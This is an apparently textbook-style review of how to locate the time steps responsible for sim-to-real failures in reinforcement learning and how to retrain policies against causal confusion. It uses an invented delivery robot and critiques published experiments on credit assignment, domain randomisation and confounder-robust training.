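While a step's switch is off and the replay is in the same state as the recording, the program copies the recorded action, reward and next state. The group first used this rule in Li, Lee and Bareinboim's *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which credits an agent's actions instead of the environment's transitions. Copying keeps the random outcomes the same in both versions, so any difference in return comes from the switches. Once a switch has put the replay in a state that differs from the recording, the program has nothing to copy and must simulate the next step.

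The paper gives two different rules for that simulation. In the main formula, the world model simulates the rest of the replay. In the appendix on the experiments, the new steps come from the real environment, as in the robot table above. If the world model simulated them instead, switching step 2 would also remove the wheel slip at step 3, so step 2 would get all 7 points of blame and step 3 none. If the program also treated a view without the poster as a new state, the harmless poster would share the blame equally with step 2. The experiments assign no blame to harmless errors, which fits the appendix's rule. But that rule requires real dynamics from states that the real episode never reached.

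The program also has to decide how to set the randomness in the new steps. Li and colleagues assume that the randomness in one state is independent of the randomness in another, so the program draws new random values. For example, a gust of wind that hit the real robot would also have hit it 10 cm further left, but under this assumption the program draws a new gust. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, show that the choice of assumption can matter a great deal. Two causal models can agree on every transition probability and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular episode. In their three-state example, one transition has an ordinary probability of 0.4, but given what was observed, its counterfactual probability could be anything from 0 to 1 without further assumptions.

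### Searching by halves

An episode of *T* steps has $2^T$ combinations of switches, far too many to replay. Li and colleagues therefore search from coarse to fine:

1. Divide the episode into two blocks, each with a single switch for all its steps.
2. Replay the episode under every combination of the blocks' switches, or under a sample of 100 if there are more than that, and compute each block's Shapley value.
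3. Drop the blocks whose credit per step falls below a threshold.
4. Halve the remaining blocks and repeat until each is a single step.

An episode of 1,750 steps takes 11 rounds. The paper gives the number of replays as of order $2^K \log T$ for *K* responsible steps. But halving splits each responsible block in two for the next round, so a round can involve 2*K* blocks and $4^K$ combinations. This fits the reported 28 replays, or seven rounds of four, for a 100-step Pong episode with one responsible step. The number of replays rises slowly with the episode's length but quickly with the number of responsible steps. Each replay can also be as long as the episode, so computing time grows faster than the number of replays.

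The search relies on two main assumptions. One is that only a few steps are responsible and all others have exactly zero credit. The other is that the responsible steps' effects have the same sign, so they can't cancel. Suppose one mismatch lowers the robot's return by 3 points and another in the same half of the episode raises it by 3. The credit for that half is zero, and the search drops both steps in the first round.

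Li and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon because systematic model errors usually compound and hurt a policy that is optimal for the model. They suggest a second search that uses the absolute change in return for cases where errors of both signs do occur. This doesn't help in the robot's case, because switching both steps together leaves the return unchanged, so the absolute change is also zero. Starting with smaller blocks could separate the two steps, but it would take more replays.

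The proof that the search finds every responsible step also requires very accurate credits. For a step that costs 3 points in a 3,000-step episode, the estimation error plus any interaction between steps within a block must stay below about 0.002 points. Trying every combination in a deterministic simulator removes the estimation error. The experiments could therefore use a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, at which the search drops a block only if its credit is practically zero. In a noisy environment, the search would keep almost every block because the block's credit would exceed that threshold.

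### Blackouts, wind and a million steps

In all the experiments, an unmodified game served as the world model and an altered copy as the real world.

In Pong, the altered copy blanked the agent's view at 15 randomly chosen steps (ten, according to an appendix, in the same episode). The agent's score fell from 21, the maximum, to 15. The search attributed the whole drop to the blackouts at steps 536 and 1311, and removing only those two restored the full score. The first did not lead to a lost point until about step 600, so an engineer who checked only the moments just before each lost point could have missed it.

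The researchers compared the search with three alternatives. One estimates the same credits without the search, by sampling sets of single steps. The other two, SHAP and LIME, are general methods for explaining a model's predictions in terms of its inputs. The table shows the average number of replays each method needed in Pong before removing the errors it ranked as most responsible for the lost return restored the full return. A dash means fewer than three of ten attempts succeeded within 5,000 replays.

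| Episode length in steps | 100 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by halves | 28 | 34 | 132 | 148 | 156 |
| Same credits without the search | 750 | 4,200 | – | – | – |
| SHAP | 1,020 | – | – | – | – |
| LIME | – | – | – | – | – |

The comparison favours the search in three ways. First, SHAP and LIME drew new random errors in each replay, so they weren't analysing the recorded episode. Second, the search's own ranking set how many steps each method could select, and nobody independently established which blackouts mattered. Replaying all 1,024 subsets of the ten blackouts would have shown this for the shorter episodes. Third, the alternatives had to consider every step, although the model differed from reality only where the researchers had planted an error. Comparing model and reality at each step would have cut the 3,000 candidates in the longest episode to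 20, but this would not work for a learned world model, which is slightly wrong almost everywhere.

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. In one altered version, the coin gave a reward of −10 instead of +10 but looked the same. In the other, each jump had a 70% chance of meeting a gust that pushed the agent one cell left, so it fell short. The search recovered the whole gap in both versions at every length from 100 to 1,000 steps, using between 28 and 276 replays. Without the search, the same credits needed 620 replays for the coin and 810 for the wind at 100 steps. At 1,000 steps, they failed on the coin and succeeded in two of ten attempts on the wind. The paper is inconsistent about how many of the ten gusts in the longest windy episode were responsible, giving both two and nine.

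The longest runs were in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. A hand-written policy circled a small room many times before walking to the goal in the centre, and the altered version subtracted 0.1 from the reward at one, two or five random steps. The search found exactly those steps in episodes of up to a million steps. Making the episode 10,000 times longer raised the number of replays less than fivefold. Without the search, finding five penalties took over 100,000 replays in episodes of only 500 steps.

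These penalties were the easiest errors to find, because they don't change what the policy does next. Each loss appears at the step that caused it, so comparing the recorded rewards with the expected ones would locate the error. The same is true of the coin. The million-step result therefore shows that the search takes little compute, but not that it can trace a delayed loss across a million steps. The blackouts and the wind do have delayed effects, but those episodes had at most 3,000 steps.

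### What a real system would add

Li and colleagues say in their limitations appendix that the method may require too much computation when many steps are responsible for the lost return, and that mismatches that help the agent can violate the same-sign assumption. The method also assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant, with no hidden confounders, which they say is often untrue in practice. They leave tests on learned world models to future work.

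Replaying real-world events may be the largest obstacle. The experiments on the altered game saved its state and restored it for each replay. As *Physical AI* points out, physical systems lack such an exact and easy reset. Even some simulators can't provide it. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* that, in robot benchmarks using the PhysX physics engine, trajectories restored from a saved state drift by millimetres to centimetres once objects touch. They had to rebuild the scene from its random seed and repeat every recorded command from the first step. With a physical robot, an engineer would need to run the replays in a second simulator fitted to real recordings, and any errors in that simulator would affect the credit assigned to each time step.

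In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) studied errors that nobody had planted. They used learned world models to predict 60 steps of Atari play from recorded actions, then replaced some predicted transitions with real ones and measured how much of the error in return disappeared. Across 44 combinations of model and game data, replacing the steps around a reward or the end of an episode removed a median of 70% of the error. Replacing the same number of random steps removed 17%, and replacing the steps with the largest pixel error removed 15%. The errors that most affect return are therefore concentrated in particular steps, and those steps don't look worse than the others.

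Their test is simpler than counterfactual debugging because the actions are fixed and a replaced step doesn't change later ones. It could not have traced a lost point back to step 536. The results also raise doubts about the search's assumptions in long episodes. In Pong, the steps around rewards made up 3.5% of each prediction, or about two steps in 60. At that rate, a 3,000-step episode would have about 100 such steps. If even a fifth were responsible, the search would have far too many combinations to try and would have to rely on samples. A learned model can also miss both points won and points lost, and those errors cancel.

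### Crediting steps and crediting factors

A step's credit describes only one episode, since step 536 has no special meaning in the next game of Pong. A factor's average causal effect (ACE) describes many episodes but doesn't show when the factor matters. Shapley values can also divide a loss among factors. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) does this for prediction models whose accuracy drops in a new environment. The players are the processes that generate the data, such as the distribution of one variable given its causes. The value of a set of players is the change in performance when only those processes shift. The method estimates this value by reweighting existing data, without replaying anything, but it requires a known causal graph.

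To diagnose causal confusion, an engineer needs to know both the time step where return was lost and the factor responsible. In the robot's trip, step 2 accounts for 4 points of the lost return because the floor looked different and the policy relied on its appearance, which is a nuisance factor. Step 3 accounts for 3 points because the wheels slipped more than the model predicted, which is an error in the model's physics. The points alone don't distinguish policy errors from physics errors. The Pong blackouts hid the ball, so the lost points don't show that the agent was following the wrong cue.

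One way to combine the approaches is to find the responsible steps and then change one factor at a time, only at those steps. Zhou and colleagues did something close to this for a simulator fault. In one benchmark task, a policy placed a can in a basket, and the physics engine sometimes threw the can out at several metres per second. They replayed each such episode with the same commands but changed one setting, the maximum speed at which the engine pushes overlapping objects apart. They changed it only for the can, from 0.1 seconds before the ejection until 0.2 seconds after it. Each replay matched the recording exactly up to the change, so any difference in the outcome came from the change. The policy's success rate on the task rose from 74% to 81%.

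Another way is to give each pair of a step and a factor its own switch. With 20 factors and 1,750 steps there are 35,000 pairs, and searching them by halves would take 16 rounds instead of 11 if few pairs are responsible. Li and colleagues did not try this. It would require a simulator that can set each factor separately at each step, and the result would still describe a single episode. To learn whether a factor matters in general, the engineer would have to repeat the search over many episodes or test the factors it identifies with the coin-toss experiment.

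## Retraining after a diagnosis

Suppose a coin-toss experiment shows that the delivery robot's policy depends on the floor's finish, with an average causal effect (ACE) of +2.5. The engineer can hide the finish from the next policy, vary it during training, or add training data in which shine and slipperiness are uncorrelated. Researchers have tried all three, and each can reduce return.

The example of the invented robot shows where the loss in return comes from. Suppose the robot can't sense friction. If the engineer picks the finish by coin toss in every training episode, the finish no longer predicts the grip, and the robot can do no better than brake the same way everywhere. Always braking early earns 8.5 and always braking late earns 6.0, so training should lead to early braking. Hiding the finish leads to the same policy.

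| Mean return | Old simulator | Finish unrelated to grip | All floors matt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the finish | 9.05 | 7.25 | 6.0 |
| Always brakes early | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Senses friction | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Retraining lowered the return in the old simulator from 9.05 to 8.5 because the robot stopped using the finish, a cue that was right nine times in ten there. In a building where the finish is uninformative, the retrained robot's return is 1.25 higher than the old one's. Comparing the first two policies only in the old simulator would make retraining look harmful.

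With a friction sensor there is no such loss, and randomising the finish also strengthens the incentive to learn to use the sensor. In the old simulator, a policy that reads the sensor has a return only 0.45 higher than one that follows the finish. Once the finish is random, its return is 2.25 higher, and 1.0 higher than that of a policy that always brakes early.

The engineer doesn't have to randomise every episode. If the finish matches the grip in a share *p* of episodes, following it earns 5 + 4.5*p*, which exceeds 8.5 when *p* is above 7/9, or about 78%. Choosing the finish by coin toss in 31% of episodes is enough to bring *p* below that. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a similar threshold in language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents learned to search on maths problems whose prompts contained a phrase that had often accompanied tasks needing a search tool.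 They did so clearly when at least 80% of the training examples with the phrase needed the tool, and hardly at all at 70% or below. The similarity to the robot's 78% is a coincidence, because that figure follows from invented returns. Whether the agents' threshold holds for other cues is an open question.

### Removing the inputs that don't matter

Lee, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning*, present CREST, a method that decides which inputs a policy needs before anyone trains it. Their policy makes one decision per task. It receives a list of context variables, such as the position, size and colour of every object, and chooses a few settings for a controller that engineers have already written, such as how far to lift a block. CREST works in a simplified simulator, which the researchers call an internal model:

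1. Draw a random scene and find controller settings that solve the task in that scene alone.
2. Change one context variable, keep the settings, and run the task again.
3. If the task now fails, keep the variable as an input. If it still succeeds, drop the variable.
4. For each variable kept, solve the changed scene and search for the smallest set of controller settings that has to change. Those are the settings that depend on this variable.

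For example, a delivery robot that brakes late might get a return of 10 on a floor with good grip. With the same braking, the return would stay at 10 if the floor became shiny but fall to 2 if it became slippery. CREST would therefore keep grip as a relevant factor and drop shininess.

CREST measures which factors the task requires, not which ones a trained policy uses, as the coin-toss experiment does. It therefore can't show whether an existing policy is confused, but it can keep the next one from becoming confused. Its result depends on where the test starts and what counts as failure. For example, braking early on a slippery floor earns a return of 9, and still earns 8 if the floor becomes grippy. If 8 counts as success, a test that starts from that scene would classify grip as unnecessary, so the engineer should start from several scenes.

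Lee and colleagues tested the method on artificial problems with 8 or 20 variables, where they knew which variables were relevant. The method never missed a relevant variable. When they added noise to the actions, it sometimes kept an irrelevant one, which is less harmful than missing a relevant one.

#### Stacking blocks

In the first robot task, an arm places one block on another among other blocks. Seven variables describe each block: two horizontal coordinates, a rotation, a height and three numbers for colour. CREST kept five of the 70 variables in a ten-block scene, the horizontal coordinates of the two blocks involved and the height of the lower one. The upper block's height cancels out because its centre starts half that height above the table and ends half that height above the top of the lower block, so it has to rise by exactly the lower block's height.

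The researchers trained three kinds of network. The first received all the variables, and the second received only the five. The third was partitioned into a small separate network for each controller setting, and each of these received only the variables that its setting depends on. All three trained first in the internal model on randomly drawn scenes, then in a detailed physics simulator that stood in for the real world. Each sample of this task took 400 times as long to produce in the simulator as in the internal model.

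To test robustness, Lee and colleagues trained with half of the colour range and then switched to the other half. They repeated the whole process ten times for each network.

| Network | Runs that needed no more training, same colours | Same, new colours | Extra training updates, same colours | Same, new colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 inputs | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.6 | 17.3 |
| Five inputs | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
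| Five inputs, partitioned | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The two smaller networks don't take colour as an input, so the slight changes in their rows are due to chance. The drop in the first row is real, but it isn't quite causal confusion, because colours were random during training and predicted nothing. The large network had learned to handle the colours it saw in training, and unfamiliar values disrupted it.

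Each network had ten attempts on a real arm with ten real blocks, without further training. The network with all inputs put the block within about 2.5 cm of its target three times and stacked it once. The five-input network got it that close nine times and stacked it four times, and the partitioned network got it that close all ten times and stacked it six times. With a formula based on the known geometry, the arm stacked the block every time, so the camera and the arm were accurate enough and the remaining errors came from the learned policies.

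#### Opening a crate

The second task, opening a hinged crate to a given angle, had 80 variables, of which CREST kept six: the crate's three coordinates, its orientation, the position of the grasp point along the hinge, and the desired angle. Trained directly in the detailed simulator, the network with all inputs needed 38.7 updates and the one with six inputs needed 16.4. After training in the internal model, they needed 12.2 and 7.0 more updates in that simulator. In an easier version of the task, changing the colours raised the extra training from 11.1 to 17.3 updates for the network with all inputs, but barely affected the other network (3.4 and 3.5).

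The partitioned network did worse than the one with all inputs, needing 14.0 updates of extra training after the internal model. Lee and colleagues suggest that the partition may not suit this task, whose internal model computes positions but no forces. Dropping inputs didn't correct the physics either. As they made the simulated crate stiffer, the six-input network's extra training rose from 3.2 updates to 16.4.

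Like ReCCoVER and the 2019 masks, CREST needs a list of separate variables, which a camera image doesn't provide. The simulator must also include every variable that will change in reality.

### Varying the factor

When the cue is part of an image, the engineer can change how the scene looks. In *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat domain randomisation as an intervention on the step that turns the world's state into an image. The program can change the scene before drawing it, for example by giving the table a new texture, or it can crop or shift the finished image.

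The paper proves that such a change is safe if it leaves the rewards and the dynamics as they were. Recolouring the background meets this condition, but recolouring the target doesn't when the task is to reach a red target, because the picture then no longer matches the reward. The paper also mentions an extreme friction coefficient as an acceptable variation, but friction alters the dynamics, so the proof doesn't cover it.

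Randomisation alone doesn't force a network to ignore the background. It can learn a separate response for each background it has seen. Mozifian and colleagues therefore add a term to training that compares pairs of pictures. An encoder φ turns picture *i* into a list of numbers $z_i$, and training minimises

$$J(\phi) = \Big(\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert_1 - \big|\hat R(z_i) - \hat R(z_j)\big| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P_i, \hat P_j\big)\Big)^2.$$

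Here $\hat R$ is the predicted reward, $\hat P_i$ is the predicted distribution of what follows picture *i* under the current policy, $W_2$ is a distance between distributions, and γ is the discount factor. The distance between two encodings should equal the difference in the pictures' consequences for the agent, now and later. A shiny and a matt picture of the same grippy floor have the same consequences for any given braking, so they should get the same encoding. The researchers call the method IBIT (Intervention-Based Invariant Transfer learning).

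A second version, IBIT-REx, adds a penalty for doing better in some variants of the scene than in others:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal R_1, \dots, \mathcal R_m) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} \mathcal R_e,$$

where $\mathcal R_e$ is the error in predicting rewards and next states in variant *e*. A model that relies on the finish predicts well where the finish matches the grip and badly elsewhere, so its errors differ between variants and the first term grows.

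Mozifian and colleagues trained robot arms in simulation to reach a target, press a button, and open and close a window, then tested them with colours and textures absent from training. Policies trained on the same variations without the extra term did well in familiar scenes and failed in new ones. IBIT and IBIT-REx generalised on most tasks, but no method reliably opened the window.

They then ran the reaching policies on a real seven-joint Jaco arm without further training, giving each method's best policy ten attempts. IBIT touched the target eight times, IBIT-REx seven, and DrQ, which used the same variations without the extra terms, five. With so few attempts, a gap of three could easily be chance, so the main evidence for the extra terms comes from the simulated tests, which the researchers repeated with ten random seeds.

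They advise that the variations need not look realistic. The training scenes had arbitrary colours and textures that didn't resemble a laboratory, but the policies still worked in one. They argue that training needs to vary the features that also vary in reality. They didn't train a policy on realistic textures for comparison, so the experiments support the claim that unrealistic variations are good enough, but not that they work as well as realistic ones. They also found the methods sensitive to their settings, and IBIT-REx was sometimes unstable early in training.

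*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the value of randomising different factors when training policies that act on written instructions and camera images. The policies trained only in simulation and were tested in more than 10,000 trials on real two-armed robots. Varying the table's height and the camera's position helped more than varying the background or the lighting, and drawing new values at every frame worked better than drawing them once per episode. Table height and camera position change how the picture relates to the movement the robot must make, so the gain probably comes less from losing a misleading cue than from learning a more general skill. A factor can be worth randomising even if the policy isn't confused about it.

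### What randomising the physics costs

Randomising a nuisance factor lowers return only when the factor was a useful cue. The best action changes with factors such as mass or friction, so randomising them can lower return by requiring a single policy to suit every value it might encounter.

Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, measured this trade-off on a simulated drone that balances a pendulum. They trained one policy with a fixed mass, inertia and motor response, and another with each of these scaled by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, redrawn every ten episodes. The randomised policy had a lower mean return than the fixed one during training (398 versus 428), but a higher return on 1,000 test episodes with randomised values (643 versus 440).

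The 46% gain is much larger than the 7% loss, but the loss is uncertain. In a separate hovering task, the same researchers' training runs typically varied by 7% in final return when only the random seed changed. They also don't report the trained randomised policy's return at the fixed values, so the loss for an owner whose drone never changes is unknown.

Randomisation helps when the real system varies or nobody has measured it. The drone's test conditions changed from episode to episode, while Rizvi and Tomar's target was one pendulum with a constant mass and length. Their finding that randomising around a measured value never helped therefore doesn't seem to contradict the drone result.

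Widening the ranges eventually hurts performance. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in its forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.27 with the wide one. Its sideways speed and turning were about the same with all three. The policy probably did worse with the wide range than with the middle one because it learned to move cautiously.

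### Training on correlations that no longer hold

Randomising one factor requires someone to have identified it. Ding, Shi and colleagues, whose example of brightness and traffic appeared earlier, aim at the hidden cause that links the factors. In Ding and colleagues' formal problem, each part of the next state depends on the current state, the action and a hidden confounder $c_t$, which has the distribution $P^c$ during training. The agent maximises its return under the least favourable distribution in the set $\mathcal U^\sigma(P^c)$, which holds every distribution within a distance σ of $P^c$:

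$$\max_\pi \; \inf_{P \,\in\, \mathcal U^\sigma(P^c)} \; E_{\pi, P}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

For the delivery robot, $c_t$ would stand for the designers' habit of pairing shine with slippery floors. Changing the distribution of $c_t$ changes how often shine and slipperiness occur together, but not how a wheel slides. Earlier methods for robust reinforcement learning allow any small change in the transition probabilities. That includes many changes that could never happen and excludes a large change in one correlation.

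Ding and colleagues prove that this matters with a small constructed problem. The agent chooses once between A and B, then collects either 1 point or nothing at each step. In training, A always gives the points, but if the hidden variable flips, only B does. An agent that guards against changes in the transition probabilities always chooses A, while one that guards against the confounder chooses by coin toss. Over 100 steps, if the variable may flip in up to 75% of episodes, A's worst mean return is 25.75, while the coin toss has a mean return of 50.5 however often the variable flips. This advantage shrinks to nothing as the permitted share of flips falls to 50%, although the theorem as printed states a fixed minimum advantage for any share above that. Under training conditions, where A returns 100, the coin toss loses about half the return.

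#### Swapping one feature at a time

In practice nobody observes the confounder, so the algorithm, RSC-SAC, imitates the effect of changing it. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that learns from stored steps. For a share β of each batch, it picks one feature *i* of the state and replaces its value with the value from another stored state $s_k$, chosen by

$$k = \arg\max_k \frac{(s_t^i - s_k^i)^2}{\sum_{j \neq i} (s_t^j - s_k^j)^2}.$$

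The rule selects a state that differs as much as possible in feature *i* and as little as possible in everything else. For a shiny, slippery floor, it would select a matt, slippery one and copy its finish.

The recorded reward and next state no longer apply to the altered state, so a second network predicts new ones. Like the network in COMPASS, it learns a sparse causal graph, in this case showing which features influence which outcomes. If the network has learned that shine doesn't affect sliding, it predicts correctly even for combinations of shine and slipperiness it has never seen. However, if shine and slipperiness match in every episode, the network may drop slipperiness from the graph instead of shine.

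Ding and colleagues built eight tasks, each with a correlation that they reversed or removed at test time. In the table, a score of 1 equals the return of plain SAC under training conditions.

| Task | Correlation in training | SAC, correlation changed | RSC-SAC, correlation changed | RSC-SAC, training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
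| Behavior | The other car always drives aggressively | 0.13 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross only on green | 0.81 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| CarType | Trucks are slow, motorcycles fast | 0.63 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Lift | Cubes on the left are green, on the right red | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Stack | The plate is on the same side as the cube | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Wipe | The stain's direction goes with the cube's side | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
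| Door | Near doors have low handles, far ones high | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

On average, SAC kept 40% of its return when the correlation changed, and RSC-SAC kept 91%. Under training conditions, RSC-SAC's return was about 2% lower than SAC's. Two methods that added random noise to the state during training kept 31% and 32% on average after the change, less than SAC without any modification.

With 1% of the data altered, RSC-SAC behaved almost like plain SAC. Between 20% and 70%, it did well under both conditions. Above 80%, it did badly under both because the policy became too cautious.

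Removing inputs is a suitable remedy only when the task doesn't need them. Ding and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, adding a penalty to plain SAC that pushes the weights in its first layer, where the inputs enter, towards zero. This helped where one of the two correlated features was irrelevant, like the cube's colour in Lift, but not where the robot needs both, like the positions of the cube and the plate in Stack. No choice of inputs can solve Stack, because the policy needs to use both positions without relying on the correlation between them.

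The method uses states of only 12 to 110 numbers, and Ding and colleagues leave images to future work. A swap can also break a real causal link between features and produce an impossible state. An engineer who already knows from a coin-toss test that the finish is the problem could swap the finish alone and run the altered scene in the simulator, without needing the learned model.

The active sampling that Gupta and colleagues tested is an alternative when there is recorded data but no simulator. In the car-racing game Enduro, it ended with about 40% more reward than uniform sampling, and it did better with 70% of the data than uniform sampling did with all of it. An active-sampling baseline averaged only 38% in Ding and colleagues' changed tasks, probably because their training scenes contained no exceptions for it to select.

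### Randomised training for language-model agents

The same idea works on software agents. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 199 tasks in which a language model must call the right tool, and altered them in 22 ways based on documented failures. Some alterations reword the request or add typos to it. Others add a second tool with the same name, give tools misleading names or descriptions, or make the first call fail with an error such as a timeout.

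Across 21 models, typos and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, duplicate tools mostly by 10 to 20, errors by about 30, and misleading names and descriptions by about 40. The most common failure in the last group resembles causal confusion. A model picks a tool whose name suggests it is cheap or fast, even though its description lists a higher cost. Larger models were no better at avoiding this mistake.

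The researchers then retrained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. They kept an existing training recipe but replaced its clean examples with altered ones. The altered examples didn't include runtime errors, which a fixed dataset can't contain. The loss from misleading names and descriptions fell from 45 points to 33, and accuracy on the unaltered tasks didn't measurably change (64% before and after). The loss from runtime errors also fell, from 32 points to 23, although the model had never trained on them. It retried failed calls more often instead of giving up. Its loss from duplicate tools stayed at about 14 points.

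Zhou and colleagues also tested how much of the gain depends on varying the right factor. Training only on altered requests and duplicate tools raised accuracy on misleading names and descriptions from 18.8% to 23.0%. Including misleading names and descriptions in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. Varying the other factors therefore produced about a third of the improvement, which supports diagnosing before randomising. All these tasks involve a single request, and they haven't tried the recipe on larger models.

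### Dropping, varying or recalibrating

An engineer can safely drop a factor if it never affects the right action, it arrives as a separate input, and the remaining inputs contain what the policy needs. The finish meets all three conditions when the delivery robot has a friction sensor. Without the sensor, dropping the finish removes the robot's only evidence about grip, so adding a sensor may be a better use of money than another round of training.

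Varying a factor during retraining is suitable when the cue is mixed into an image or when the factor will differ between sites. It is also the remedy when two relevant factors always appear in the same combination, as the cube and the plate do in Stack. In that case, the engineer samples each factor independently.

Recalibrating means replacing a wrong value in the simulator with a measured one, which COMPASS does inside its training loop. It suits a factor that affects the dynamics and has one stable real value, such as the friction of a single warehouse floor. For tasks that need precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics first, then randomising only within the remaining uncertainty.

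Retraining may also need to correct the strength of a correlation. If the engineer visits real buildings and finds that the finish matches the grip on 85% of floors, a robot without a friction sensor should keep using the finish, because that earns 8.8, compared with 8.5 for always braking early. At 70%, following the finish earns 8.15, so the robot should ignore it. The policy's ACE for shine is +2.5 in both cases, so the engineer can't use it to decide whether the robot should follow the finish.

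### Estimating the effects again

An ACE applies only to the policy it was measured on, and retraining produces a new policy. The new policy may have stopped using the old shortcut and started using another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes this in neural networks as the Whac-a-Mole effect, in which suppressing one shortcut increases reliance on another.

Suppose the robot simulator's designers also placed a yellow cone beside every floor they made look wet. The first policy follows the shine and ignores the cones, so a coin-toss test gives an ACE of +2.5 for shine and 0 for cones. For the next round of training, the engineer randomises the finish but leaves the cones where they were. The cones still match the grip on 90% of floors, so without a friction sensor, the best policy follows them and earns 9.05.

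Retraining kept the return in the simulator as high as before and brought the ACE of shine to zero on both kinds of floor, but it raised the ACE of the cones from 0 to +2.5. In a building with no cones, the retrained robot brakes late everywhere and gets a return of 6.0. The old robot got 7.25 there if the floor's finish was unrelated to its grip.

The engineer would have caught this by retesting every factor, including those that had no effect the first time. Randomising the finish and the cones together, but independently of each other, would have prevented it. *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that a complete set of such edits leaves a model with only the real cause to rely on, but an engineer can only edit the cues that someone has thought of. The policy can also create new cues through its own behaviour, as Suau and colleagues' agents did when they settled on fixed paths through the maze.

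Even when every nuisance factor has zero effect, a policy may still ignore a factor it should use. A robot that has a friction sensor but always brakes early passes the tests for shine and cones, but earns 8.5 when 9.5 is possible. The fault appears when the tester sets the floor's grip directly. The robot earns 9 on slippery floors, the same as a policy that uses the sensor, but only 8 on grippy floors, where the other policy earns 10.
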